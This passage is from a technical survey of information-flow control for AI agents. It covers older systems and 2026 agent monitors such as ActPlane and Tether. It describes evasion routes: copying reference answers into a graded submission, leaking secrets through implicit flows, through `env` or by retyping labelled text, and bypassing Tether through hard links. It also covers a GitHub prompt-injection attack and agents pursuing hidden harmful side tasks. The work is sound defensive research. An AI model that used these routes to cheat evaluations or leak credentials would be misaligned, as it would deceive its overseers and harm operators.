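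Taint mode would do little for the example container. A Perl program could still read and print both variables, since Perl does not check what a program prints. Taint mode would mark every line of the log and every reference answer as tainted, but it would mark the task files too, so the marks would not distinguish them. The program could copy an answer into `/work` as long as the new file's name was not tainted. Taint mode also ignores implicit flows. It therefore does not limit what a program reads or where secrets go, and only guards against certain mistakes by honest programmers.

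*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) used a similar technique to protect secrecy on Android phones. It modified the runtime that executed apps so that each variable carried tags showing which kinds of personal data it contained, such as the phone's location or identification number. When an instruction combined two variables, the result got both sets of tags. To save time and memory, it kept only one set of tags for each file and each message between apps. When tagged data reached the network, TaintDroid recorded which app had sent the data and to what destination, but did not block it.

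In 2010 the researchers monitored 30 popular apps and found that 20 of them potentially misused private information. According to the longer *TaintDroid* paper of 2014, a repeat in 2012 found a similar proportion. The word "potentially" matters because a tag shows that data left the phone but not whether the user had agreed to it. The study still revealed much that users couldn't have seen for themselves, and it did so without the apps' source code.

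The 2010 *TaintDroid* paper reports a 14% slowdown on a processor-intensive test, and the 2014 version reports 32%. Both describe the effect on interactive apps as negligible, presumably because these apps mostly wait for the user or the network. TaintDroid's slowdown is much smaller than that of Flume's system calls, though the tests measured different things.

TaintDroid's overhead was low partly because Enck and colleagues decided to ignore implicit flows. Tracking them would have slowed the phone further and required analyzing each app's possible branches, much as Jif does. An app that tests each bit of a phone number and sets an untagged variable to match can therefore send the number out without leaving a record. TaintDroid could provide good evidence about ordinary apps, whose programmers were not trying to hide anything from it, but no guarantee against an app written to evade it.

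A tracker like TaintDroid could tag `SCENARIO` as "eval" and `DEPLOY_TOKEN` as "cred", whereas none of the operating systems above labels them separately. It would give the grading log one set of tags for all 1,000 lines. A copy of a reference answer would keep its tag if the code that made the copy ran inside the runtime. Most shell commands are native programs, which the processor executes directly, and TaintDroid did not follow data through their instructions. An agent could still read all four items. If it used the log to choose the better of two repairs it had already written, the file it submitted would have no tag.

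## Why earlier systems were little used, and what agents change

Sabelfeld and Myers surveyed three decades of research in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003) and found that this research had had little impact on commercial systems. They still thought that checking flows with a compiler might soon become part of standard security practice. A year later Steve Zdancewic, one of the developers of Jif, wrote that information-flow mechanisms "have not been widely (or even narrowly!) used". Askarov and Sabelfeld quote this remark in *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (2005), their account of writing a large program in Jif.

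Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, agrees that the field had had little practical impact. Smith points out that two full languages with flow checking, Jif and Flow Caml, already existed, so the main problem probably wasn't a lack of working tools. Researchers have proposed many other reasons, but most come from people who built the systems, not from companies that decided against using them, so they are informed guesses unless numbers support them.

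### Label creep and slowdown

Label creep is the build-up of labels until almost everything is restricted. Sabelfeld and Myers trace it to implicit flows. Since a monitor can't determine what a skipped branch would have changed, the safe response is to keep a process's label high for the rest of the run once it has tested a secret. Its results then carry labels too restrictive for their purpose. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating secure computers, prescribed run-time labels of this kind, which Sabelfeld and Myers say proved too restrictive for general use.

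Label creep is a good explanation for the failure of run-time labels, but it doesn't explain why so few people used Jif. Jif's compiler examines both branches of an `if` statement, so it can lower the program-counter label again afterward.

Slowdown explains even less of why the earlier systems were little used. Flume's slowdown could matter to a busy website, but Jif adds little or no work when a program runs, and HiStar didn't slow down a virus scan.

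### The work of writing labels and policies

Askarov and Sabelfeld's program lets two people play poker over a network without trusting each other or a dealer. It has about 4,500 lines, while the largest earlier Jif programs they knew of had 500 and 800. A graduate student first wrote it in ordinary Java, which took about 60 hours. Converting it to Jif took 150 hours, and a version in which each player runs a separate process took another 80. These figures exclude the time spent learning Jif.

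The conversion alone therefore took two and a half times as long as writing the program. This was one programmer converting one program, and someone with more practice would have been faster, but much of the extra work would arise in any conversion. The student had to label variables and methods, describe the flows through each Java library class the program used, and handle every error that could interrupt the program. A label on one variable affected the methods that used it, which led to several rounds of rewriting. Jif had no good debugging tools, so ordinary faults were easier to find in the Java version.

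The benefits were harder to see. Jif did uncover leaks in the Java version, such as errors that could reveal something about the secret values that caused them, but Askarov and Sabelfeld say it isn't obvious how anyone could exploit these leaks. Jif's guarantee also depended on the handwritten library descriptions. The description of Java's standard array-copying function omitted the fact that the function changes memory, so the compiler allowed a program to copy a secret array into a public one.

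Labels are of little use until somebody has chosen a policy. Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006) built an email program in Jif and found that the language could handle low-level security goals, but they needed additional tools, services and language extensions to state and enforce the application's policy. Myers says in *Programming with Explicit Security Policies* that there is no expressive, practical way to specify what a system must and must not do. He thinks it would probably be infeasible to show that existing systems satisfy a specification even if there were one, so programmers should write the policy along with the program. That advice is little help to an organisation that already depends on millions of lines of code.

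Operating systems that track labels require fewer changes to programs, as the wiki on Flume showed, but the difficulty then lies in the operating system itself. According to a US National Science Foundation grant summary on Grantome, adding flow control to an existing operating system is slow and difficult, and the result often can't keep up with changes in commercial software. The summary was part of a proposal to build a new system from scratch, so the applicants had reason to stress this problem.

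### Declassification in almost every program

Noninterference allows no information to flow from secret data to public output, and few useful programs can meet that standard. Smith gives examples besides the login check. An encrypted message depends on the secret text inside it. A census office has to keep each person's answers private but publish the totals. A seller releases information once a customer has paid.

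The main class of the poker program declassifies data at 14 points. Two release public keys and settings. Another eight release signatures, encrypted cards and other data that the protocol protects by encryption. One releases a flag showing whether drawing a card succeeded. The last three release a player's secret encryption key and secret shuffle after the game, so the opponent can check for cheating.

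Jif makes review easier, because a reviewer looking for intended leaks can read 14 statements instead of 4,500 lines. But the reviewer has to understand the cryptography to judge them. The last three are safe only at the right time, since a player who receives the opponent's key during the game can see the opponent's cards. Jif can restrict who may release data and where in the program, but not when, so Askarov and Sabelfeld had to enforce the timing with a flag that the program checks as it runs.

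Smith also distinguishes between helping an honest programmer and stopping malicious software. It is reasonable to let an honest programmer add declassification statements. If the code might be malicious, someone should check its declassification statements before accepting them, and the analysis has to work without the programmer's help. Code written by an agent is closer to the second case even if nobody suspects malice, because if the agent could add declassification statements to its own programs, the model would be deciding when to lift the restrictions on itself.

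### False alarms and covert channels

The best numbers concern false alarms. In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues ran a Jif-based checker on six pieces of security software written in ordinary Java. Three check remote logins, and three perform encryption or related calculations. The researchers examined the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as real only if they could confirm that the leak could occur in a real run.

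| Type of flow | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit, through unchecked exceptions | 757 | 51 | 706 |
| Other implicit | 113 | 94 | 19 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

(The third row and the number of real leaks in the second are calculated from the published totals.)

An unchecked exception is an error, such as using a missing object, that Java doesn't require a programmer to plan for. If it happens in code that runs only when a secret has a certain value, the crash reveals something about the secret. The checker has to warn of a possible leak unless it can prove the error is impossible, and usually it can't.

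A tool that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms but missed 145 of the 162 leaks. Tracking all flows would have found every leak, but a programmer would have had to read more than five alarms for each one. Without the alarms from unchecked exceptions, 130 alarms would remain, 111 of them real. King and colleagues suggest showing explicit flows first, then implicit flows that don't involve exceptions, and alarms from exceptions last.

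King and colleagues say that false alarms could well be why most tools don't check implicit flows. Their study supports this but doesn't prove it, because nobody asked the toolmakers why. They chose login and encryption code because it was likely to contain real implicit leaks, so the proportion of false alarms may be even higher in ordinary software.

Covert channels are a less convincing explanation. They carry information through something designed for another purpose, such as how long a program runs, how much power it draws or whether it uses up the memory. Sabelfeld and Myers consider them the greatest challenge in preventing leaks. But access control, which nearly everyone uses, doesn't close them either. They matter most to a buyer who expects a program to signal secrets deliberately.

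### Military systems and separate machines

Armed forces had strong reasons to use labels because they already classified their documents. According to Multicians, a website on the history of the Multics operating system, the US military at first either dedicated a computer to each secure application or cleared the computer completely between jobs. In the late 1960s some users, including the Military Airlift Command, wanted to keep data of several classification levels on one machine. Bell and LaPadula's rules addressed this need, and the Orange Book later built on them.

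*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how US strategy moved from paying for research and new systems to evaluating commercial products. But the Orange Book's criteria didn't suit the products that most customers were starting to buy. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* notes that the book's seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers, and offices were beginning to connect theirs. An article reposted on the Information Security News mailing list adds that companies and the military faced different threats, and that Bell and LaPadula's model ignored many of companies' everyday concerns. The article gives no figures, but it agrees with Schaefer about networks.

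Even the military sometimes made little use of these systems. LOCK was designed to exceed the requirements of A1, the highest security class. Cryptosmith's *LOCK* calls the project modestly successful because a couple of dozen systems went into use in military command centres.

Virtual machines and containers made the older military practice of separation cheap, because one physical computer can run many separate systems. An operator can delete each system when its job is done. The programs inside need no labels and few changes. Separation also limits what a program can read, because other data isn't on its system.

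This substitute probably reduced the demand for labels, but it can't fully explain why they were little used. Zdancewic made his complaint in 2004, years before containers became common and after three decades of research on flow control. Separation fails when one job needs both secret data and a connection to the outside world. Programmers can often split an ordinary program to avoid this, giving one part access to the database and another access to the network. An agent's work is harder to split when the agent has to read a customer's record before deciding what to look up online.

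### The methods that spread

A few limited forms of flow control did become common. Perl has a taint mode, and Ruby had something similar. Code scanners with taint analysis search a program for paths from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. King and colleagues describe one for C called Cqual. A programmer can mark the result of `getenv`, which looks up environment variables, as tainted and require the first argument of the print function `printf` to be untainted. Cqual then reports any chain of assignments and function calls that connects the two.

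Cqual treats the variable as dangerous here because an attacker might have set it. The rule ignores whether the value is secret, so it would not protect `SCENARIO` in the example container. Scanners can also protect secrets. Scrash, for example, uses Cqual to find sensitive data that should be removed from crash reports. In both cases, the scanner checks what a program does with data after reading it.

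Some operating systems also use mandatory labels, which ordinary users can't override. SELinux, which Android and Red Hat's versions of Linux turn on by default, labels processes and files, and its policy lists which kinds of process may open which kinds of file. This is type enforcement, a method LOCK also used. Windows has given each process an integrity level since 2007. By default, a process can't change files with a higher level, but it can usually still read them. Neither system tracks data through a program. A process that may read a secret file and write to a public one can copy the secret text into the public file without SELinux detecting it. But SELinux can keep an agent from reading the reference answers if somebody has written a rule that denies access.

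All these methods let many people benefit from rules that a few specialists wrote. Perl's developers decided which operations to treat as dangerous, and Linux distributors and Microsoft ship default policies. Existing programs usually need few changes. The methods also ignore implicit flows, which avoids most false alarms but means they can't guarantee noninterference.

Most of them protect trust rather than secrecy. Untrusted input can let an attacker take over a program, so there is an obvious reason to control it. But trust labels show only where data came from, so an agent that has read only trusted files can still break the booking service. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a program can damage data without any outside influence, just by computing it incorrectly. Li, Mao and Zdancewic argue in *Information Integrity Policies* that flow rules provide a weaker kind of integrity than people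 need in practice.

### What agents make easier and harder

An agent's requests already pass through a harness, so the harness can store the labels and check them before each tool call. This avoids having to annotate the source code of the programs behind the tools, which Jif would require. Models can also draft labels and policies, which should reduce the labour that made the poker program so slow to convert. A person still has to review the drafts, because a policy that wrongly allows a release will cause no visible error.

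Slowdown matters even less with agents. If a label check adds 10 milliseconds to a command and the model takes five seconds to choose each command, the check adds 0.2% to the total time. A check that took 50 times as long would add only 10%.

Agents make label creep worse. Jif's compiler can prove that the statements after a branch don't depend on the secret, but nobody can prove the same about a model's later output, so everything the model writes has to carry the context label.

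Policies also become harder to write in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that the developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because the app has a fixed set of functions. An agent has no fixed program to analyse. If a user asks it to comment on a GitLab issue that the work is done, it should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The system could clear the context and work out a new policy, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. If the system keeps the context, untrusted text in it might influence the new policy.

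A model that makes security decisions will also sometimes get them wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, so 1% of unauthorised attempts succeed. If a task requires 200 such decisions and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A fixed rule would give the same answer every time, so it is safer to have a model draft a policy for a person to review than to have it approve each action.

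It can also be unclear where to check an action. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish between opening a message and sending one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, where the difference is visible. Shell commands pose a similar problem. The harness can check a command's text, but the text doesn't necessarily show which files the program will open.

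Finally, agents have to follow some of the instructions they find, such as those in a tool's documentation. A rule that no outside text may influence an action would therefore stop much legitimate work, just as noninterference rules out a login check. The operator has to decide which outside text to trust, and may have to decide again for each task.

### Microsoft's and GitHub's 2026 integrations

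In 2026 Microsoft began adding information-flow control to software that many developers already use. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and for Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents. The prototypes build on the system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues that uses explicit secrecy. Many of the agents' tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a harness use tools supplied by another program, called an MCP server.

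The main example is an attack on coding agents that use GitHub. A stranger opens an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one. The agent, which has access to both, reads the issue, fetches the private data and posts it as a public comment. In a system with labels, reading the issue marks the agent's context as untrusted, and fetching the private data marks it as private. A policy forbids public posts from a context with both labels. This policy doesn't interrupt an agent that works only with public repositories or only with private ones.

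GitHub's MCP server can now attach the necessary labels to the results it returns if the user turns this on. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The user doesn't have to write any labels, but the automatic ones are coarse. A private repository may contain an outsider's bug report that somebody pasted in, and the agent would treat that text as trusted.

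Copilot CLI's support is experimental. A user turns it on with an environment variable, `FIDES_IFC`. The harness then updates a context label after each tool result and attaches that label to later tool calls. If a call breaks a policy, the user sees a dialog. The harness has built-in policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. Microsoft describes no policy for shell commands in this version, so it probably wouldn't protect the example container from a command that lists all environment variables.

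Microsoft's second example shows how label creep affects an office assistant. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. After the agent reads both, only Alex may read its context, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The check correctly stops the agent from answering Marco on its own. But if everything the agent writes carries this label, it can't answer Priya without approval either, even if the reply contains nothing from Marco's email. After a morning of messages, nearly every reply might need Alex's approval. Microsoft warns that relying on people to approve actions scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. It gives no figures for how often the new checks interrupt users.

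A sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows any message that the agent produces in a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it allows the message only if everyone in the channel may read its content, and otherwise asks the user. This enforces robust declassification, which means that an attacker who can influence the system should learn no more than one who only watches it. The policy guards against prompt injection, but not against an agent's own mistakes. The grading log and the deployment token in the example container both come from the operator, so the policy would let an agent that had read only trusted material post either one to any channel.

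Agent Framework lets developers hide untrusted tool results from the main model. The main model receives a variable in place of the text and can use a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract information from the text. It can also reveal the text to itself, which taints its context, so hiding limits what the agent reads only until then. Microsoft's sample configuration hides untrusted text, not secrets such as the token.

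Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that adds labels and policies to MCP servers without changing the servers. For each tool, somebody has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its outputs, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. A server with 20 tools could require up to 60 of these tasks. This is less work than converting the server to Jif, but it has to be repeated when the tools change. Microsoft plans to propose a common way of including labels in MCP, which would let each server's developers do this work once for all their users.

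For tools that nobody has labelled, Microsoft suggests using the descriptions that MCP servers already provide. The system could always allow a tool that only reads and doesn't contact the outside world. It could label results as untrusted if the tool does, and as private if the tool requires a login. A tool for reading local files usually does neither, so an agent could open `/mnt/reference` and the answers would enter its context labelled trusted and public.

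## Tracking labels through files and processes while an agent works

Microsoft and GitHub's prototypes attach labels to the results of tool calls. That works for a tool that reads one known source, such as a GitHub issue. But a shell command can read almost anything on the machine, and the harness usually has no record of what the command read. Several systems published in 2026 therefore monitor each command at the operating-system level and pass labels between files and processes as it runs.

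### Why labels on tool calls fail for a shell

Write σ(*r*) for the label of a source *r*. If a tool may read any of the sources *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the only label that is certain not to understate the secrecy of its result is the join of them all:

label(result) = σ(*r*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ σ(*r*ₙ)

A tool that opens one file named in its argument has one source, so its result gets that file's label. The shell in the example container has as its sources everything its account can read, including the grading log, the reference answers and both environment variables. Every shell result therefore gets the label {eval, cred}, even when the command only runs the booking service's tests. As a result, the agent's first shell command closes all three sinks. Christodorescu and colleagues call this extreme label creep "label explosion".

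The harness could try to infer from the command's text which files the command will open. This is hard because agents often do many things in one call. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 with only a shell used a median of two to four commands per call, depending on the task set. The count excludes repetitions in loops and anything inside a script, so a Python program that opens 500 files counts as one command.

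Some harnesses don't try to track which files a shell command touches. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a shell tool's description that warns the model of this and suggests running `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. Those commands show which files changed, but not which files the original command read.

Better tool descriptions would help little when an agent uses a shell. *AgentArmor* (2025) presents a system that derives labels for a tool's results from the tool's description and parameters. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP servers declare what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Both ideas suit tools with a fixed purpose, but a developer can truthfully declare in advance only that a shell may read and change anything that the account it runs under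 can.

Label checks between tools can also fail once the model has seen the data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tests a runtime that checks labels when one tool passes data to another through a managed reference. An agent that had read the text itself could retype it as an ordinary argument to another tool, and the retyped text did not carry the label. The runtime can prevent this by giving the agent only the reference, but this fails if the agent can get the text another way, as it often can through a shell.

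### How ActPlane spreads labels

ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues, labels processes, files and network connections from inside the Linux kernel, without requiring advance knowledge of what a command will do. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. A process passes its labels to any process it starts. A process that reads a file gains the file's labels, and a file gains the labels of any process that writes to it. Labels spread through network connections in a similar way.

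An operator, or an agent working for one, writes the rules in a short language. This rule, adapted from an example in the paper, keeps the contents of `.env` files on the machine:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-local:
    block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
    because "Data from .env must stay on this machine."
```

ActPlane stores each object's labels as 64 bits, one per label, so it can track up to 64 labels at once. It joins two sets of labels with a bitwise OR, which sets a bit in the result if either input has it set. Suppose the last bit stands for `SECRET`, the one before it stands for customer data, and the other 62 are zero.

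1. A script starts with the label 00 and reads `.env`, which has the label 01. The script's label becomes 00 OR 01 = 01.
2. The script writes something to `/tmp/a`, so that file's label becomes 01.
3. A second program, which has already read customer data and has the label 10, reads `/tmp/a`. Its label becomes 10 OR 01 = 11.
4. The second program tries to open a network connection. The kernel finds the `SECRET` bit set and refuses before the connection opens.

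The second program never opened `.env`, and nothing in the tool calls showed that it would use the network. A harness that checked only the names of the two commands would have had no reason to block either. ActPlane then passes the rule's explanation to the agent so the agent can try something else. A rule can also just notify the agent, or kill the offending process just after it acts.

This rule lets the agent read `.env` and limits only what happens next. Another rule in the same language can stop the agent from opening the file.

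*ContractWarden*, which describes a competing system, reports a gap found by testing ActPlane. ActPlane checks a process when it opens a connection but not when it sends data over one that is already open. A program can therefore open a connection, read `.env`, and then send out the secret.

### Who writes the rules

To learn what rules programmers already set for agents, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files from 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or restricted some action. About 17% concerned things like tone or reasoning, which an operating system cannot observe, and 38% required inspecting a file's contents. Another 29% concerned a single event, such as deleting a file. The remaining 16% depended on several events, as in "run tests before committing".

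Few of the rules were ready to enforce. Of those that depended on several events, 95% left details for the reader to fill in, such as which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 read each project and draft the rules. It produced valid ActPlane code for all 607 rules that the system could enforce, at about $0.03 per rule, compared with the $11 they estimate a programmer would cost.

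A valid rule can still be the wrong one, and few of the drafted rules concern protecting secrets. About 97% of their clauses concerned running programs or writing files, and two thirds only notified the agent. Programmers wrote the instruction files mostly to make agents follow the project's procedures, which probably explains why few rules cover what an agent may read.

### The 190-trace test

To test enforcement, Zheng and colleagues picked 38 of the rules and had an agent generate five realistic work sessions for each. Two sessions complied with the rule. The other three broke it, one through an ordinary tool call, one inside a script, and one inside some other file whose name gave no hint of the violation. The researchers replayed each session, let a second agent continue for up to five steps, and had a model judge the outcome.

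| Method | Correct outcomes, of 190 | Violations handled, of 114 | Compliant sessions disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Labels on tool calls (FIDES) | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

Like the other two methods that look only at tool calls, FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, did about as well as ActPlane when the violation was in the call itself but caught almost none of the hidden violations. This is good evidence that tracking has to continue below the tool call. However, most of the rules in this test concern procedures, which FIDES was not built to enforce, so we can learn little from it about how well FIDES protects secrets.

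ActPlane without explanations detected 75% of violations, nearly as many as the full system's 77%. Its row looks worse because the judge counted a violation as handled only if the agent learned of it and tried to comply, and an agent that received a bare refusal usually didn't. Someone guarding a password needs the connection refused, whatever the agent does next. By that measure, the full system scores 77%, compared with 34% to 40% for the three methods that look at tool calls.

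A 77% detection rate is too low for an important secret. The misses came mostly from drafted rules that were too narrow, while rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. After the drafting model revised its rules once using evidence from the misses, detection rose to 95%. That figure comes from the same sessions, so it would probably be lower on new ones.

### What ActPlane costs to run

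Zheng and colleagues measured a 1.9% slowdown on a replayed agent session with 32 rules in force. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100.

*ContractWarden* reports far higher overhead for the same software. On tests that do little except open and read files, ActPlane added 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one. *ContractWarden*'s own system added 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the physical one. The two sets of results are compatible, because Zheng and colleagues also found that opening a file took 23 times as long with ActPlane and 100 rules (13.4 microseconds) as without ActPlane (0.58). A command that opens 1,000 files would take about 13 milliseconds longer, which would matter for a database server but hardly for an agent.

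### Labels and the model's context

Process labels can be lost when data passes through the model. If a command prints `.env`, the harness sends the secret to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers, and the model can include the secret in the next command. The label survives only if the harness process takes it on and passes it to every command it starts later. The rule against connections then applies to the harness too, so the operator has to exempt the model provider's address. Otherwise, the agent stops working as soon as it reads the secret.

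*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) passes marks as ActPlane does, from a process to the processes it starts, from processes to the files they write, and from files to the processes that read them. It also has a rule that fits this situation, which gives a process's mark to its parent when the process ends. The parent of a shell command is usually the harness or something the harness started, so the harness inherits the mark whether or not it used the command's output. *ContractWarden*, by much the same group, includes a test that requires the opposite, that a restricted process leave its parent unrestricted when it exits. The parent still becomes restricted if it reads the process's output through a pipe (a direct channel between two programs). This approach is more precise as long as the system detects every channel.

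Agent-Warden records events but does not block them, leaving that to future work. In tests, it slowed workloads by 0.2% to 3.5% and reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 30 runs on each of four set-ups. Its mark shows whether an agent may have influenced a file or process, not how secret the data is. The mark can disappear when the computer restarts or runs short of memory.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of label, a number that identifies one exchange with the model. The software captures the text of the exchange just before encryption and just after decryption, then passes the number on to the processes, files and connections that result. In one test, an agent installed a harmful script and set the system's scheduler to run it every hour. The scheduler is not part of the agent's process tree and ran the script long after the agent's request,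 but the script's file still carried the number, which linked the script to the exchange that had caused it.

AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. To limit label creep, it starts a new number with each independent prompt and records a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. Like Agent-Warden, AgentLoupe does not limit what an agent reads or does. An operator could still use its records to find which exchange led an agent to open the grading log, and so from what point a test is unreliable.

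### How Tether tries out a command

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) keeps a label for the model's context alongside the labels on files. It also delays a command's effects until it has checked them.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a separate scratch folder. A proxy holds outgoing network requests, and a tracing program records the command's system calls. Tether infers a series of simpler actions from this record, such as a read, a copy or an upload, and checks each one against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether commits the changes to the real files and releases the requests. If not, it discards both.

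Let *T* be the context label and σ(*f*) the label on the contents of file *f*. The main rules are:

- **Read *f*:** *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*), and the file's label stays the same.
- **Write to *f*:** σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*, because the agent may be writing down something it has read.
- **Copy *f* to *g*:** σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*), joined with a label for the folder that holds *g*. *T* stays the same.

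A label on tool calls cannot express the copy rule. When an agent runs `cp secret.txt report.txt`, the data moves but the agent doesn't see it. Tether raises the label of `report.txt` and leaves the label of the agent's context unchanged, so the agent can still send public files over the network but can't send the report. In the paper's main example, Tether allows an agent to upload a status report, then refuses the identical upload command after the agent has copied a confidential inventory over the report. Tether also refuses the upload if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files first.

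Tether selects among these actions based on what a process did. If the process read some files and then printed anything, Tether counts all those files as read by the agent. If it read one file and then wrote to another, Tether treats the write as a copy. If it read several files before writing, the written file's new label is the join of their labels. If it read none, the text must have come from the agent, so Tether applies the write rule.

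This is deliberately cautious. A script that reads one file and writes unrelated text to another still passes the first file's label to the second, because system calls don't show what happened in the script's memory. But a test run that opens only public files leaves the context label at {}, whereas a label fixed in advance for the whole shell would have raised it to the top.

### How well Tether worked

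Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two collections of software tasks. In some sessions the agent did only its assigned work, while in others it also pursued a harmful side task. They used one policy throughout, with labels and permitted destinations set for each task.

| Collection | Attacks blocked | Honest sessions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
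| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

By comparison, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the honest sessions. When given Tether's policy in writing, it interrupted fewer honest sessions than Tether did (3.5% against 4.7% overall) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%). It could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

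Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files and 7 from connections to undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct, though an operator might prefer to be asked. The other 17 came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder, including restricted ones. Tether treats the agent as having read every file the command opens, even if none of the file's text appears in the output. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of working from system calls.

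The perfect score covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and was one Tether can interpret. Tether can't yet follow data through a database or a process that keeps running after the command has finished. A stricter policy could block both, but many legitimate tasks need them. Sistla and colleagues count another 28% of sessions in the first collection and 22% in the second that require a person or a model to judge what the agent wrote. For example, an agent that deliberately puts a fault into a file it is supposed to edit breaks no flow rule.

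There are other reasons to expect worse results in practice. Sistla and colleagues used a model to help refine their policy on sessions from the benchmarks, so the policy may fit those tasks unusually well. The recorded agents also didn't know about Tether and couldn't adapt to it. In a separate test, a model trying to get around an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not follow hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero on a set of ten tasks. Tether's tracing program is also slow, and the paper gives no figure for the delay.

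### The example container under Tether's rules

Tether accepts any lattice, so the operator can use the same labels as before. Suppose that the grading log and the reference answers have the label {eval}, the task files have {}, and the policy permits every read. The agent has already written a second version of the repair, `repair-b.py`, using only the task files. It then runs these commands in order:

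| Command | Inferred action | Context label afterwards | Label of the changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat /work/booking.py` | Read | {} | no file changed |
| `cp /mnt/reference/booking.py /work/booking.py` | Copy | {} | {eval} |
| `cat /work/booking.py` | Read | {eval} | no file changed |
| `echo "check 29 February" > /work/notes.txt` | Write | {eval} | {eval} |
| `cp /work/repair-b.py /work/booking.py` | Copy | {eval} | {} |

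The second command copies a reference answer into the submission, but the agent doesn't learn the answer until the third command. The label goes with the copy, so a check on the file would detect the answer.

In the last row, the agent has seen the reference answer and picks the version of its own repair that is closer to that answer. The submitted file still gets the label {}, even though the answer influenced the choice, because explicit secrecy permits this kind of implicit flow. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't guarantee noninterference, because it observes only one run and can't compare it with what the agent would have done otherwise.

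The copy rule also appears to miss some explicit flows. Suppose that the agent, having read the answer, runs this command:

```
sed 's/.*/check 29 February/' /work/todo.txt > /work/hint.txt
```

The command replaces every line of a harmless file with text from the agent's context and saves the result. The published rules treat it as a copy because it reads one file and writes another, so `hint.txt` gets the label of `todo.txt`, which is {}. A check on the submission therefore has to join the file's label with the context label, as Tether's rules for uploads do. With such a check, the agent can no longer submit once it has seen the answer, even if the final file is clean.

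Tether doesn't protect the two environment variables. The command `env` prints every environment variable without opening a file, so Tether detects no read of restricted data and the context label stays at {}. If the agent puts `$DEPLOY_TOKEN` into a web request, Tether treats the request as coming from a process that has read nothing secret. The operator still has to remove the two variables from the environment before the agent starts.

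### Which policies refuse reads

The policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests has four levels of secrecy: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. It blocks any command that would bring Secret data into the agent's context. The agent may read Sensitive data, but afterwards it can send data only to hosts on the local network and the task's own services, and it can't gain administrator rights.

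Sistla and colleagues proved with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that no sequence of permitted actions can bring Secret data into a context that starts without any. The proof covers the actions that Tether infers from system calls, so it holds for a real computer only if Tether infers them correctly. The successful attacks on early versions exploited mistakes in that inference. The proof does not cover the environment variables, because they have no label.

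Used unchanged in the example container, this policy would give the operator little protection. It treats unlisted files as Public, so the agent could read the grading log and the reference answers. If the operator marked both as Secret, the agent could read neither. It could still copy a reference answer into `/work`, because the policy applies secrecy rules to reads, writes and network traffic but not to copies. The copy would be labelled Secret, which helps only if somebody checks the labels before grading.

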